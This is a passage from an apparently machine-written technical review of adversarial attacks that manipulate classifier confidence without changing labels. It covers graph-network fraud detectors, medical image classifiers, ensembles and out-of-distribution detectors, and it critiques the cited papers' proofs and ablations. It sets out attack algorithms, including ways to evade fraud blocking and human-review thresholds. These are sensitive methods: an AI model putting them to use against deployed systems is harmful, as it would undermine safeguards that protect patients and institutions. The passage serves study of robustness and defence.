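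The attack also corrects mistakes because its objective contains the true label. One network misclassified a picture of a mosque as a water tower with 67.2% confidence. After the attack, it classified the picture correctly with 4.7% confidence. These corrections make the model look more underconfident than a label-preserving attack would, since accuracy can rise while confidence falls. An attacker who doesn't know the true label y, or who wants to keep the model's mistakes, can replace y with the predicted class.

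Cheng and colleagues' perturbations worked poorly on other networks. They use a signed calibration score that is negative when a model is underconfident. With full access to the network, the attack brought the score to between −0.24 and −0.72. When they fed the altered images to a different network, its score stayed between 0.02 and 0.07, which is still slightly overconfident. Transfer was stronger in Obadinma and colleagues' study, where perturbations crafted on a vision transformer reduced a ResNet's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.729. We can't tell which objective transfers better, because the two studies used different models and attacks, and the tables in Cheng and colleagues' draft that should compare their attack with the gap attack are empty.

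A model's owner can use the same kind of target during training. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes Mirage, a method that lowers a model's confidence on a chosen region of inputs. In that region, it minimises the KL divergence between the model's output and a uniform distribution with some extra probability on the correct class. The model still gives the right label, but with so little confidence that a system which declines uncertain cases would turn away the people whose inputs fall in that region. Label smoothing uses a similar formula, but to help a model generalise.

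### When the attacker can only add or remove connections

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack graph neural networks in *The Confidence Trap*. These models classify each node in a network by combining information from the node and its neighbours. In a bank's fraud detector, for example, the nodes could be accounts and the edges transactions. A fraudster who trades with both honest and fraudulent accounts might lower their fraud score from 99% to 60%. The detector would still label the account fraudulent, but the bank might no longer block it automatically.

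The attacker here can't make a small change. An edge is either present or absent, so the entry Aᵢⱼ of the graph's adjacency matrix is 1 or 0. A standard method, the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA), treats the entries as if they were continuous and estimates how much each flip would change the loss L:

ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂Aᵢⱼ) · ΔAᵢⱼ, where ΔAᵢⱼ is +1 for a new edge and −1 for a removed one

It then flips the edge with the best estimate and repeats. Dang and colleagues assume the attacker has full access to the model but can change only edges that touch the target node, since a fraudster controls only their own transactions.

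The first attempt combined FGA with the gap objective, and it often failed. A single flip can change the probabilities so much that the runner-up overtakes the predicted class and the attack has to stop. In many cases the first flip changed the label, so the attack ended without making any permitted change. These failures occurred mostly among predictions with confidence around 0.55, where the top two classes are often close. Even the successful attacks left the confidence far above 1/K.

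Dang and colleagues blame the constant slope of the gap between the top two classes. If flipping an edge moves a small amount of probability from the top class to the runner-up, the gap shrinks by twice that amount, however close the two classes already are. Moving the same probability to a third class shrinks the gap by only the amount moved. The gap objective therefore keeps favouring the edges most likely to change the label.

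Their replacement is the reverse KL to uniform. Moving a small amount of probability from class c to class k lowers it by that amount times ln(p_c/pₖ). At (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), the factor for probability moved from the top class is 0.25 for the runner-up and 0.81 for the third class. Near a tie, the objective thus favours edges that strengthen the less likely classes, and such edges are less likely to change the label. Their own explanation is that the derivative with respect to pₖ, ln(K·pₖ) + 1, is small for unlikely classes, so those classes change little and the label is harder to flip. This doesn't quite work, since the logarithm becomes a large negative number as pₖ approaches zero.

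A better objective still can't rule out a flipped label, because an edge has its full effect however small the gradient is. Dang and colleagues therefore add three more components. The complete attack, which they call UGCA, runs as follows:

1. Put the original graph in a queue.
2. Take the five best graphs found so far. If the target node still has its label, use the reverse KL to uniform as the loss. If the label has changed, switch to −ln p for the original class, which pulls the label back.
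3. Estimate how much each possible flip would lower the loss, and multiply this by R, the estimated gap between the top two classes after the flip.
4. Make each of the five flips with the highest scores in a separate copy of the graph, and add the copies to the queue.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to five times, and return the graph that gives the original class the lowest probability.

Step 3 is the reranking. If a flip would probably change the label, R is negative and the edge drops to the bottom of the list. Suppose the attacker has three candidates:

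| Edge | Estimated fall in loss | Estimated gap afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.010 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |

Reranking correctly rejects edge A. Edges B and C both keep the label, and B lowers the loss more, but reranking puts C first because multiplying by R favors a wide gap. The beam search in steps 2 and 4 partly compensates by following several edges instead of one. It also lets the attack pass through a graph with the wrong label and recover.

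The published pseudocode needs two corrections. It ranks the graphs by the original class's probability and returns the first one without checking its label, so it could return a graph that doesn't meet the attack's condition. Step 2 also compares the label with the true class instead of the predicted class. This makes no difference when the model is right, but when it is wrong, the attack would push it towards the correct answer instead of lowering its confidence in its prediction.

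### How much comes from the objective and how much from the search

Dang and colleagues compared four methods on 100 attacks each:

| Method | Time | Successful attacks | Mean change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 2.1 s | 100 | −0.237 |
| IGA, another gradient-based method | 15,921 s | 0 | 0 |
| FGA with the gap objective | 4.9 s | 76 | −0.285 |
| UGCA | 9.5 s | 100 | −0.364 |

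UGCA is clearly the best of the four, but random flips achieve about two thirds of its effect in less than a quarter of the time. Graph networks seem to lose confidence easily when their connections change, whatever the attacker's objective.

UGCA's advantage over FGA may come entirely from avoiding failures. Judging by the entry for IGA, a failed attack seems to count as a change of zero. If so, the 76 successful FGA attacks lowered the confidence by 0.285/0.76 = 0.375 on average, slightly more than UGCA did.

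An ablation, in which Dang and colleagues added the components one at a time, gives a closer look. They measured the calibration error after the attack for nine calibration methods, which are techniques for making a model's confidence match its accuracy. These are the averages over the nine methods on three networks of scientific papers linked by citations:

| Attack | CiteSeer | Cora | CoraML |
|---|---|---|---|
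| Gap objective | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Reverse KL to uniform | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.047 |
| The same, with reranking | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| The same, with the label switch | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.051 |
| The same, with beam search | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.069 |

Changing the objective accounts for about half of the total increase on Cora, somewhat less on CiteSeer and a quarter on CoraML. Beam search accounts for 37% to 61%. Reranking helps a little, while the label switch slightly lowers the average on all three graphs. The switch may be more useful once the beam search can follow several graphs at a time. On PubMed, a fourth citation network, changing the objective had almost no effect on a model calibrated by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant. The error stayed at about 0.074 until beam search raised it to 0.135.

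The paper's text overstates the effect of some components. For temperature scaling on Cora, it credits reranking with raising the error from 0.048 to 0.089, but this is the effect of all four components together. Reranking alone raised the error from 0.073 to 0.079. The ablation also never combines beam search with the older gap objective, so a better search might have made that objective work too.

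Attack strength hardly affected DCGC, a calibration method that adjusts the weights of the graph's edges. Its calibration error on Cora was 0.028 under both the weakest and the strongest attack, down from 0.047 before the attack. Dang and colleagues recommend methods of this kind, but the low error doesn't prove that the model's confidence held steady. If the model was overconfident to begin with, the attack could have improved its calibration by lowering its confidence.

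The errors in the ablation are also strangely small. The ordinary ECE can't be smaller than the difference between accuracy and average confidence. If an attack lowers the confidence of a well-calibrated model by 0.36 and keeps its labels, the ECE should therefore be about 0.36, yet the averages above stay below 0.10. The likely reason is that Dang and colleagues used the class-wise ECE that they define in their appendix:

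class-wise ECE = (1/K) Σₖ Σₘ (|Bₘᵏ| / N) · |acc(Bₘᵏ) − conf(Bₘᵏ)|

For each class k, this measure sorts all N nodes into bins Bₘᵏ by the probability the model gives to k. It compares the average probability in each bin, conf, with the share of its nodes whose true class is k, acc. Dividing by the number of classes, K, makes the result much smaller. On Cora, which has seven classes, when confidence falls by 0.36, the class probabilities change by a total of 0.73, counting both losses and gains. Dividing this by seven gives about 0.10.

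### The worst case for calibration

Dang and colleagues also prove a theorem about perfect attacks, which can set the confidence to any value without changing the label. For a model with K classes, they give these calibration errors:

- underconfidence: accuracy − 1/K
- overconfidence: [(K − 2) · accuracy + 1] / K

They conclude that more accurate models, and models with more classes, are more vulnerable to both attacks.

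The first formula is right for the ordinary ECE. A perfect underconfidence attack lowers every confidence to 1/K, so all predictions fall into one bin and the ECE is the difference between the accuracy and 1/K. If the hospital's model is right on seven scans out of ten, the ECE is 0.70 − 0.33 = 0.37. With a hundred classes and the same accuracy, it would be 0.69.

The formula fails for the class-wise ECE, which the proof sets out to use. If every output is uniform, each class has a probability of 1/K on every node. If the classes are also equally common in the test set, 1/K is the share of nodes in each class, so the class-wise error is zero even though the underconfidence attack is perfect. The class-wise ECE may also understate the strongest attacks in the ablation, since the error could start to fall as the outputs approach uniform.

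The second formula is wrong for both measures. A model that is always right and fully certain has no calibration error, but with an accuracy of 1 the formula gives (K − 1)/K, which is 0.67 for three classes and 0.9 for ten.

The proof miscalculates the accuracy within a bin. After a perfect overconfidence attack, the model gives each class a probability of either 0 or 1. For each class k, one bin holds the nodes to which the model gives k a probability of 0. The paper defines this bin's accuracy as the share of its nodes that belong to k, all of which the model misclassified. The proof instead counts every correct prediction in the bin, such as a malignant scan labelled malignant when k is benign. Each correct prediction therefore counts as an error for all K − 1 other classes.

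With the definition applied as written, each wrong prediction counts twice, once for the true class, which the model missed, and once for the class it chose instead. Averaged over the classes, this gives

class-wise ECE after a perfect overconfidence attack = (2/K) · (1 − accuracy)

The ordinary ECE is simply 1 − accuracy. For three classes, the formulas compare as follows:

| Accuracy | Theorem | Class-wise ECE | Ordinary ECE |
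|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.567 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 0.90 | 0.633 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 1.00 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |

The correction reverses the conclusion about overconfidence, since the error falls as accuracy rises and doesn't increase with more classes. The paper's own measurements fit the corrected formula much better. On Cora, the error after the overconfidence attack was between 0.041 and 0.070, depending on the calibration method. For a model with seven classes and an accuracy of 0.85, the theorem gives 0.75 and the corrected formula gives 0.043.

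### Doubt between two classes or among all of them

*Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks* (Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues, 2026) introduces two attacks on vision models, one for each kind of doubt. The first makes the model uncertain between two classes, and the second, ConfSmooth, spreads the uncertainty over all classes.

Ambiguity between benign and malignant corresponds to the target distribution (0.50, 0.50, 0), and ConfSmooth's goal corresponds to the uniform distribution. Unlike the gap objective, a forward KL to (0.50, 0.50, 0) would also remove probability from the inflamed class, and its gradient would vanish at the target, so the attack wouldn't keep pushing past the tie. An attacker who wants to preserve the label could use (0.51, 0.49, 0) instead.

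Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested six network architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, on seven image collections, including handwritten digits, everyday photographs, radar images and medical scans. Their attack beat the best earlier underconfidence attack in 14 of the 15 combinations of data and architecture they tried, often by a wide margin. They also used the new attacks to train more robust models, a defence they call Underconfidence Adversarial Training.

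Which kind of doubt does more damage depends on how the system measures uncertainty. With a thousand classes, a tie between two has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, while the maximum is 6.91. If the system sends an input to a person only when the entropy is above 3, the pair attack doesn't trigger a review, and the attacker has to spread the probability over more classes. If the system instead sends inputs with confidence below 0.60, both attacks work, and the pair attack needs to raise the probability of only one other class. The pair attack may also look more natural to the reviewer, since a scan that could be either benign or malignant is familiar, whereas a model that gives a thousand classes equal probability looks broken.

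## How can an attack make a model too sure of itself?

An overconfidence attack can pull the output towards a one-hot distribution on the predicted class c, or push it away from the uniform distribution u. These objectives reward different outputs, even though they sound similar.

### Towards certainty or away from uniform

The forward KL to a one-hot target on class c is −ln p_c, so minimising it raises the probability of the predicted class, whatever happens to the rest. To move away from uniform, the attacker can maximise either the forward KL, KL(u‖p), or the reverse KL, KL(p‖u), which equals ln K − H(p). For the hospital's scan, where the model predicts benign, the three objectives give these values:

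| Output (benign, malignant, inflamed) | Confidence | KL to one-hot on benign | Forward KL from uniform | Reverse KL from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.324 | 0.297 |
| (0.50, 0.50, 0) | 0.50 | 0.693 | infinite | 0.405 |
| (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) | 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.378 | 0.865 |
| (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.90 | 2.996 | 0.934 | 0.704 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | infinite | 1.099 |

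The output (0.50, 0.50, 0) has a confidence of only 0.50, but its forward KL from uniform is infinite. As with the targets on the non-predicted classes, a zero probability for a single class is enough to cause this. A very small probability also makes the forward KL large. It is 2.43 for (0.50, 0.4999, 0.0001), compared with 1.38 for an output that gives benign a probability of 0.95.

Reverse KL reaches its maximum, ln 3 = 1.099, only when one class holds all the probability. Below that maximum, a higher reverse KL doesn't always mean higher confidence. For example, it is higher for (0.50, 0.50, 0) than for the clean output, although the confidence is 0.50 for the former and 0.70 for the latter. Reverse KL also treats all classes alike, so the attacker needs a label check to reject outputs such as (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), which favour a class other than benign. The one-hot target avoids both problems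 because it ranks outputs by the probability of benign.

The one-hot target also works better when the model is unsure. Suppose the output is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). The gradient of the forward KL from uniform is p − u = (0.067, 0.017, −0.083), so a step away from uniform also raises the runner-up's logit. One unit step on the logits gives (0.422, 0.351, 0.227), and reverse KL gives almost the same result. One unit step towards the one-hot target gives (0.623, 0.211, 0.166). At an exactly uniform output, both divergences from uniform have a zero gradient, while the one-hot target still gives the attacker a direction to step in.

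### Which answers are worth raising

In the hospital example, extra confidence harms the patient only when the diagnosis is wrong. Raising every confidence therefore does little harm to an accurate model, and may even improve its calibration. Obadinma and colleagues did this to a vision transformer with 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The model had been underconfident, so raising its average confidence from 0.882 to 0.974 lowered its ECE from 0.064 to 0.043.

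The attack has to target the predicted class, not the true one, because lowering the loss on the true label also corrects the model's mistakes. The Inverse Adversarial Attack of Cheng and colleagues, the underconfidence attack from the previous section, has this side effect.

Ordinary attacks, which raise the loss on the true label, also make a model overconfident, but they do so by changing its answer. In Cheng and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD with a budget of 0.02 left the model's average confidence 0.85 above its accuracy.

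### Raising confidence only on the errors

Galil and El-Yaniv combined the two directions in 2021. Their Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones, without changing any label:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to the input, and take its sign. Without access to the model, use proxy networks.
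2. If the prediction is correct, subtract ε times this sign from the input. If it is wrong, add it.
3. Run the target model on the result. If the label is unchanged, use this input.
4. Otherwise halve ε and return to step 2. After 15 failures, leave the input as it was.

Of the ten predictions in the first section, five had a confidence of 0.92, with four correct, and five had 0.70, with three correct. Suppose the attack moves the seven correct predictions to 0.55 and the three wrong ones to 0.95. With a threshold of 0.80, the hospital accepted five predictions before the attack, one of them wrong. Now it accepts three, all wrong, and sends every correctly diagnosed scan to a doctor. The ECE is 0.60, but the average confidence has fallen from 0.81 to 0.67, which is closer to the accuracy of 0.70. An operator who compares only the average confidence with the accuracy would conclude that calibration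 had improved.

Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage to selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. They ranked the inputs by confidence, kept a share with the highest confidence and computed the error rate among those kept. Averaging this error rate over all possible shares gives the area under the risk-coverage curve. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, this average would equal the model's overall error rate.

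The table shows the result for five networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The attacker had no access to the target network, and the ten proxies were all of the ResNet50 type:

| Target network | Overall error rate | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 14.2% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
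| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9% | 6.7% | 8.1% | 21.0% | 36.0% |
| VGG16 | 26.5% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 20.8% | 29.8% |

With the largest budget, about 13 of the 255 colour steps, all five averages exceed the overall error rate, so a user would do better to choose which answers to trust at random than to trust the confident ones. With a budget of about one colour step, only ResNet50's average exceeds its overall error rate, probably because the proxies share its architecture.

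Full access to the model makes the attack much stronger. With ε = 0.005, almost all of the most confident 20% of EfficientNetB0's predictions were wrong. This is close to the worst possible ranking by confidence, since only 22.3% of all its predictions are wrong.

The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that determines whether it answers. With a ResNet18 as its base and CIFAR-10 images, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.12% to 7.5% when the attack targeted this output. It rose to 8.0% when the attack targeted the ordinary class probability, even though SelectiveNet does not use that probability to determine whether it answers.

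ACE can overshoot because it takes a single step. On VGG16, the smaller step of ε = 0.005 caused more errors than ε = 0.05 for a user who kept more than 60% of the answers. Galil and El-Yaniv proposed an iterative version to fix this, and later attacks on confidence do search in many steps. ACE also requires the attacker to know the true labels. A more accurate model could supply them, and someone attacking the lending company could do without them by raising the confidence of every approval, right or wrong.

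### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a family of four attacks, all of which keep the predicted label:

- **Underconfidence:** narrow the gap between the predicted class and its closest rival, as in the previous section.
- **Overconfidence:** minimise 1 − p_c.
- **Maximum miscalibration:** use the overconfidence attack on wrong predictions and the underconfidence attack on correct ones. Like ACE, this requires the true labels.
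- **Random confidence:** draw a target between 1/K and 1 for each input, then raise or lower the confidence until it gets there.

The random attack aims to make confidence meaningless while the individual values still look reasonable. The maximum attack aims for the largest possible ECE. If the accuracy is a and the attack is perfect, the correct predictions all have a confidence of 1/K and the wrong ones a confidence of 1. The calibration error is then

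a · (1 − 1/K) + (1 − a) · 1 = 1 − a/K

For the hospital's model, with three classes and an accuracy of 0.70, the limit is 0.77. With a hundred classes it would be 0.99.

Obadinma and colleagues ran each attack in two versions with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The black-box version builds on Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it helps. It runs for up to 1,000 rounds per image. The white-box version takes ten steps of PGD. Large steps tend to change the label, so this version discards part of each update, using a dropout rate of 0.95 when lowering confidence and 0.2 when raising it.

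They attacked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-100, on Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and on GTSRB (German traffic signs). Each cell gives the ECE after the black-box attack, then after the white-box one:

| Model and data | Accuracy | Before | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 / 0.213 | 0.124 / 0.072 | 0.606 / 0.187 | 0.558 / 0.187 |
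| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 / 0.388 | 0.028 / 0.018 | 0.397 / 0.375 | 0.344 / 0.353 |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 / 0.233 | 0.029 / 0.020 | 0.419 / 0.226 | 0.399 / 0.217 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 / 0.277 | 0.043 / 0.045 | 0.616 / 0.260 | 0.549 / 0.236 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 / 0.489 | 0.081 / 0.086 | 0.415 / 0.488 | 0.364 / 0.435 |
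| ViT, GTSRB | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 / 0.321 | 0.029 / 0.037 | 0.519 / 0.302 | 0.454 / 0.292 |

Every attack except the overconfidence attack raised the ECE severely. Both versions of the overconfidence attack lowered it in four of the six cases. The overconfidence attack did the most damage on the ResNet with CIFAR-100, where the average confidence reached 0.996 and the ECE reached 0.124. That ECE is close to the limit derived in the previous section, 1 − accuracy, which is 0.119 here.

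The maximum attack stays far below its theoretical limit. Its white-box version never beats the plain underconfidence attack, although it should be at least as strong. One possible reason is that an error with raised confidence and a correct answer with lowered confidence can partly cancel in the ECE if they land in the same bin. There are also few errors whose confidence can be raised, between 3% and 12% of the predictions.

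The white-box attacks are weaker than the black-box ones on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, despite having more information. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the measures that keep the label fixed, which remove the most effective gradient steps. The white-box attacks also get only ten steps, while the black-box attacks get up to 1,000 rounds. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much access to the model helps an attacker.

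Raising confidence takes more work than lowering it. Obadinma and colleagues selected images with a confidence of about 0.90 or 0.80 and counted the queries needed to move it by ten percentage points. These are the averages on CIFAR-100:

| Model | From 0.90 down | From 0.90 up | From 0.80 down | From 0.80 up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.5 | 36.5 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| ViT | 20.0 | 883.7 | 8.8 | 55.8 |

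Softmax explains part of this, because the attacker has to move the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Going from 0.90 to 0.80 changes them by 0.81, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 changes them by 2.40, about three times as much. From 0.80, going down to 0.70 changes them by 0.54 and going up to 0.90 by 0.81, a ratio of 1.5. The ResNet's query counts have similar ratios, 4.3 and 1.5. The ViT's ratios of 44 and 6 are much larger, so something else in that network must also make higher confidence harder to reach.

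Standard detectors of adversarial examples are less reliable against these attacks. SpectralDefense, which looks for traces in an image's frequency spectrum, perfectly separated ordinary Square Attack images on CIFAR-100 from clean ones. It scored 94.2 against the white-box overconfidence attack but only 52.3 (50 is guessing) against the black-box version. The black-box attack stops once the confidence exceeds 0.99, and the median image needed only one query, so many of the attacked images had hardly changed.

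### Models that measure their uncertainty in other ways

Some systems do not rely on one softmax output. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and a deep ensemble runs several separately trained networks. If the outputs disagree, the system treats the prediction as uncertain. Ledda and colleagues compared two ways of making such a system overconfident. The first minimises the variance of the S outputs:

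minimise (1/S) Σₛ ‖pₛ‖² − ‖p̄‖², where p̄ is the average output

The second, the stabilising attack (STAB), minimises −ln p̄_c, where c is the class with the highest probability in the average output. This loss is the forward KL divergence from a one-hot target at c to the average output.

Minimizing the variance across runs doesn't guarantee high confidence, because every run can return the same uncertain output. If every run returns (0.50, 0.50, 0), for example, the variance is zero but the confidence is only 0.50. The one-hot target addresses both variance and low confidence, since the average output can reach (1, 0, 0) only if every run returns (1, 0, 0).

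The experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. STAB reduced both the variance and the entropy more than the variance attack did, and neither attack lowered the model's accuracy. A third attack, which targeted the most probable wrong class, worked less well at first. Uncertainty rose while the outputs were moving from one class to another, and fell only after most of them had reached the new class. An attacker who only wants to make the model more confident can therefore save effort by leaving the predicted class unchanged.

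Galil and El-Yaniv had seen something similar when they attacked networks with dropout. The ordinary class probability was a better target than the entropy over many runs, except with very small budgets.

The two studies disagree about ensembles. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles were more resilient than single networks, and that larger ensembles were more resilient than smaller ones. Ledda and colleagues found that ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tried. An attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced the variance to about 10⁻⁶ for an ensemble of five, but only to about 10⁻⁴ for a network trained with dropout.

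Different measures may explain much of the conflict. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the ranking of right and wrong answers, and an attack can give every input a tiny variance without spoiling that ranking. Ledda and colleagues' attack also had 150 steps to fit five fixed networks, whereas dropout draws new variants of the network on every run.

Segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, needs a different target. Uncertainty is highest along the edges of objects, where the label has to change abruptly, and the variance attack could not remove it there. Ledda and colleagues instead pushed the prediction for every pixel towards the image's most common class, usually the background. With a budget of 2/255, this removed the edges and their uncertainty, but it also erased the objects from the segmentation.

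### Inputs from outside the training distribution

If someone gives the hospital's classifier a scan of the wrong organ, all three answers are wrong. An attacker who raises the model's confidence on such an input does harm whichever class the model picks, and doesn't need true labels to know this. Many systems try to reject unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution. The simplest detector rejects an input when the model's confidence is low. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that should slow down when fog covers the road. If an attack makes the foggy image look familiar, the car doesn't slow down.

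The attack on such a detector is an overconfidence attack. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) showed that an attacker can alter out-of-distribution images so that the model assigns them, with high confidence, to any class the attacker chooses. Unaltered images didn't give the attacker this control, because the model rarely assigned them to some classes.

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) attacks the detector on both unfamiliar and familiar images. On an unfamiliar image, the attack minimises the entropy of the model's output, which raises the reverse KL from uniform. On a familiar image, it minimises the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, so that the detector wrongly rejects the image. Both attacks use ten steps of PGD from a random start and can change the image by at most a single colour step.

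The classifier in the following table was trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images come from six other collections. Chen and colleagues set each detector to accept 95% of the familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. The AUROC is the probability that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Let through, no attack | Let through, attack | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack |
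|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 51.7% | 99.98% | 91.6% | 10.3% |
| ODIN (rescaled softmax) | 25.8% | 93.5% | 93.9% | 28.5% |
| Mahalanobis (distance in the network's features) | 31.0% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 32.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 4.5% | 99.99% | 98.5% | 25.1% |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 4.2% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 34.3% |

Outlier exposure trains the model to give uniform outputs on a large set of unrelated images. It produced the best detectors here, but a change of one colour step pushed all five AUROCs below 50%, meaning the detectors scored unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones more often than not.

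However, the attack changed both groups of images, so the table does not show how much of the damage comes from overconfidence alone. The result also depends on the data. When the familiar images were traffic signs, the AUROC of outlier exposure fell only from 99.9% to 96.1%.

Using larger models did not solve the problem. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) used small perturbations to fool the strongest detectors of the time, including ones based on CLIP, a model that links images with text. The attacks made in-distribution images look out-of-distribution and vice versa. Combining several detectors helped defend against them.

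Ledda and colleagues tested the same weakness in systems that measure disagreement. They mixed 600 familiar images from CIFAR-10 with 900 unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100 and had each system reject the images it rated most uncertain. Without an attack, the systems mostly rejected the unfamiliar images first, but as the attack budget grew, they began to reject the familiar ones first.

The attacker doesn't always need gradients. *ATOM* (2020) describes a black-box attack that uses common distortions to make 75 versions of an unfamiliar image and submits the one the detector scores as most familiar. A stronger version then adds a PGD perturbation.

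A gradient-based attack can fail even when a model is vulnerable. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) adapts Auto-PGD to maximise confidence around an unfamiliar input. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3, the attack often got stuck on the paper's own defended models because its random start had moved the image to a region where the output was completely flat, leaving no gradient to follow. The paper therefore adds attacks crafted on other models. Without them, one of the older defences would have looked much more robust than it was.

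Detectors trained to resist these attacks do better but remain vulnerable. In *RODEO* (2025), a defended detector learns one CIFAR-10 class at a time and has to recognise the other nine as unfamiliar. Its average AUROC was 87.4% on clean images and 69.3% under AutoAttack.

### Divergence, single probability or variance

None of the overconfidence attacks above has a KL divergence in its formula, but some are equivalent to one:

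| Attack | Quantity it changes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Galil and El-Yaniv, ACE | p_c, up or down | single probability |
| Obadinma and colleagues, overconfidence | 1 − p_c | single probability |
| Obadinma and colleagues, underconfidence | p_c minus the closest rival | two probabilities |
| Ledda and colleagues, minimum variance | variance across outputs | variance |
| Ledda and colleagues, STAB | −ln p̄_c | single probability, equal to the forward KL to a one-hot target |
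| Cheng and colleagues, Inverse Adversarial Attack | cross-entropy to the true label and to uniform | forward KL to a mixed target, plus a constant |
| Chen and colleagues, unfamiliar inputs | entropy | reverse KL from uniform, with the sign reversed, plus a constant |
| Chen and colleagues, familiar inputs | cross-entropy to uniform | forward KL to uniform, plus a constant |

For a single network, maximising p_c, minimising 1 − p_c and minimising −ln p_c give the same PGD step, because their gradients differ only by a positive factor or by a sign that cancels when the attacker minimises instead of maximising. ACE's step on a wrong answer is therefore the same as one step towards a one-hot target. The steps can differ when the attacker adds a second objective, because the gradient of p_c has an extra factor of p_c. This makes it weak when the model is unsure among many classes, which is when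 the gradient of −ln p_c is strongest.

Chen and colleagues use forward KL away from uniform in a defence. To train a more robust detector, they perturb unrelated images to maximise the cross-entropy to uniform, then teach the model to be unsure about the results. An image can score highly on this objective by making the model rule out a single class, even if the model isn't confident in any other. The attack that the detector will face minimises entropy instead, so some of the training images may be poor imitations of it.

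## Does a larger divergence mean more misclassification?

A larger divergence means more misclassification only up to a point. An attack can raise the divergence a lot without changing the model's answer, because the divergence adds up changes across all the classes, while the answer changes only when another class's logit overtakes the highest one.

If the cross-entropy to the true label is below ln 2 = 0.693, the true class has more than half the probability, so the answer is right. If it is above ln K, where K is the number of classes, the true class has a probability below 1/K, so another class must be more likely and the answer is wrong. Between these values, which are 0.693 and 1.099 for the hospital's three classes and 0.693 and 6.908 for a thousand classes, the answer can be right or wrong. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) works around the same difficulty by using the smallest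 loss that a successful attack can have, because it finds no tractable formula linking the loss to the gap between logits.

Misclassification requires a minimum KL divergence from the clean prediction, but no divergence is large enough to guarantee it. The smallest change that removes the scan's benign label gives benign and malignant a probability of 0.45 each, which is a KL divergence of 0.147. Above that value, the label may or may not change, because an output can have an infinite KL divergence just by giving inflamed a probability of zero, even if benign is still the most likely class.

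*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) proves a similar limit for logits. If the top logit leads by γ, the label can change only if the vector of logit changes has a length of at least γ/√2. The smallest such change lowers the top logit by γ/2 and raises its rival by the same amount. The scan's top logit leads by 1.25, so changing the label requires a length of at least 0.89, but a much longer change that only raises the benign logit keeps the label.

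An attacker who finds the highest possible loss can even miss a wrong answer that was within reach. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with a linear classifier and three classes. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker can move the input by an ℓ₂ distance of 0.8. Logits of (0, x₂ + x₁, x₂ − x₁) fit the description and give these results:

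| Attack | Perturbation | Output | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) | 0.55 | right |
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, 0.80) | (0.38, 0.31, 0.31) | 0.97 | right |
| Largest lead for a rival | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | 0.92 | wrong |

The cross-entropy attack raises both rival classes together, so it fails for the same reason that a spread target flips fewer labels. *SDM* (2026) reports this pattern for PGD, which on some inputs reaches a high loss without changing the answer, while another method finds a wrong answer at a lower loss. The paper calls these PGD results "high-loss non-adversarial examples".

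Losses that measure one class's lead over another do not have this problem. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) shows that the logit margin and the difference of logits ratio (DLR) are negative for every correct prediction and zero or positive for every wrong one.

### Four objectives on the same classifier

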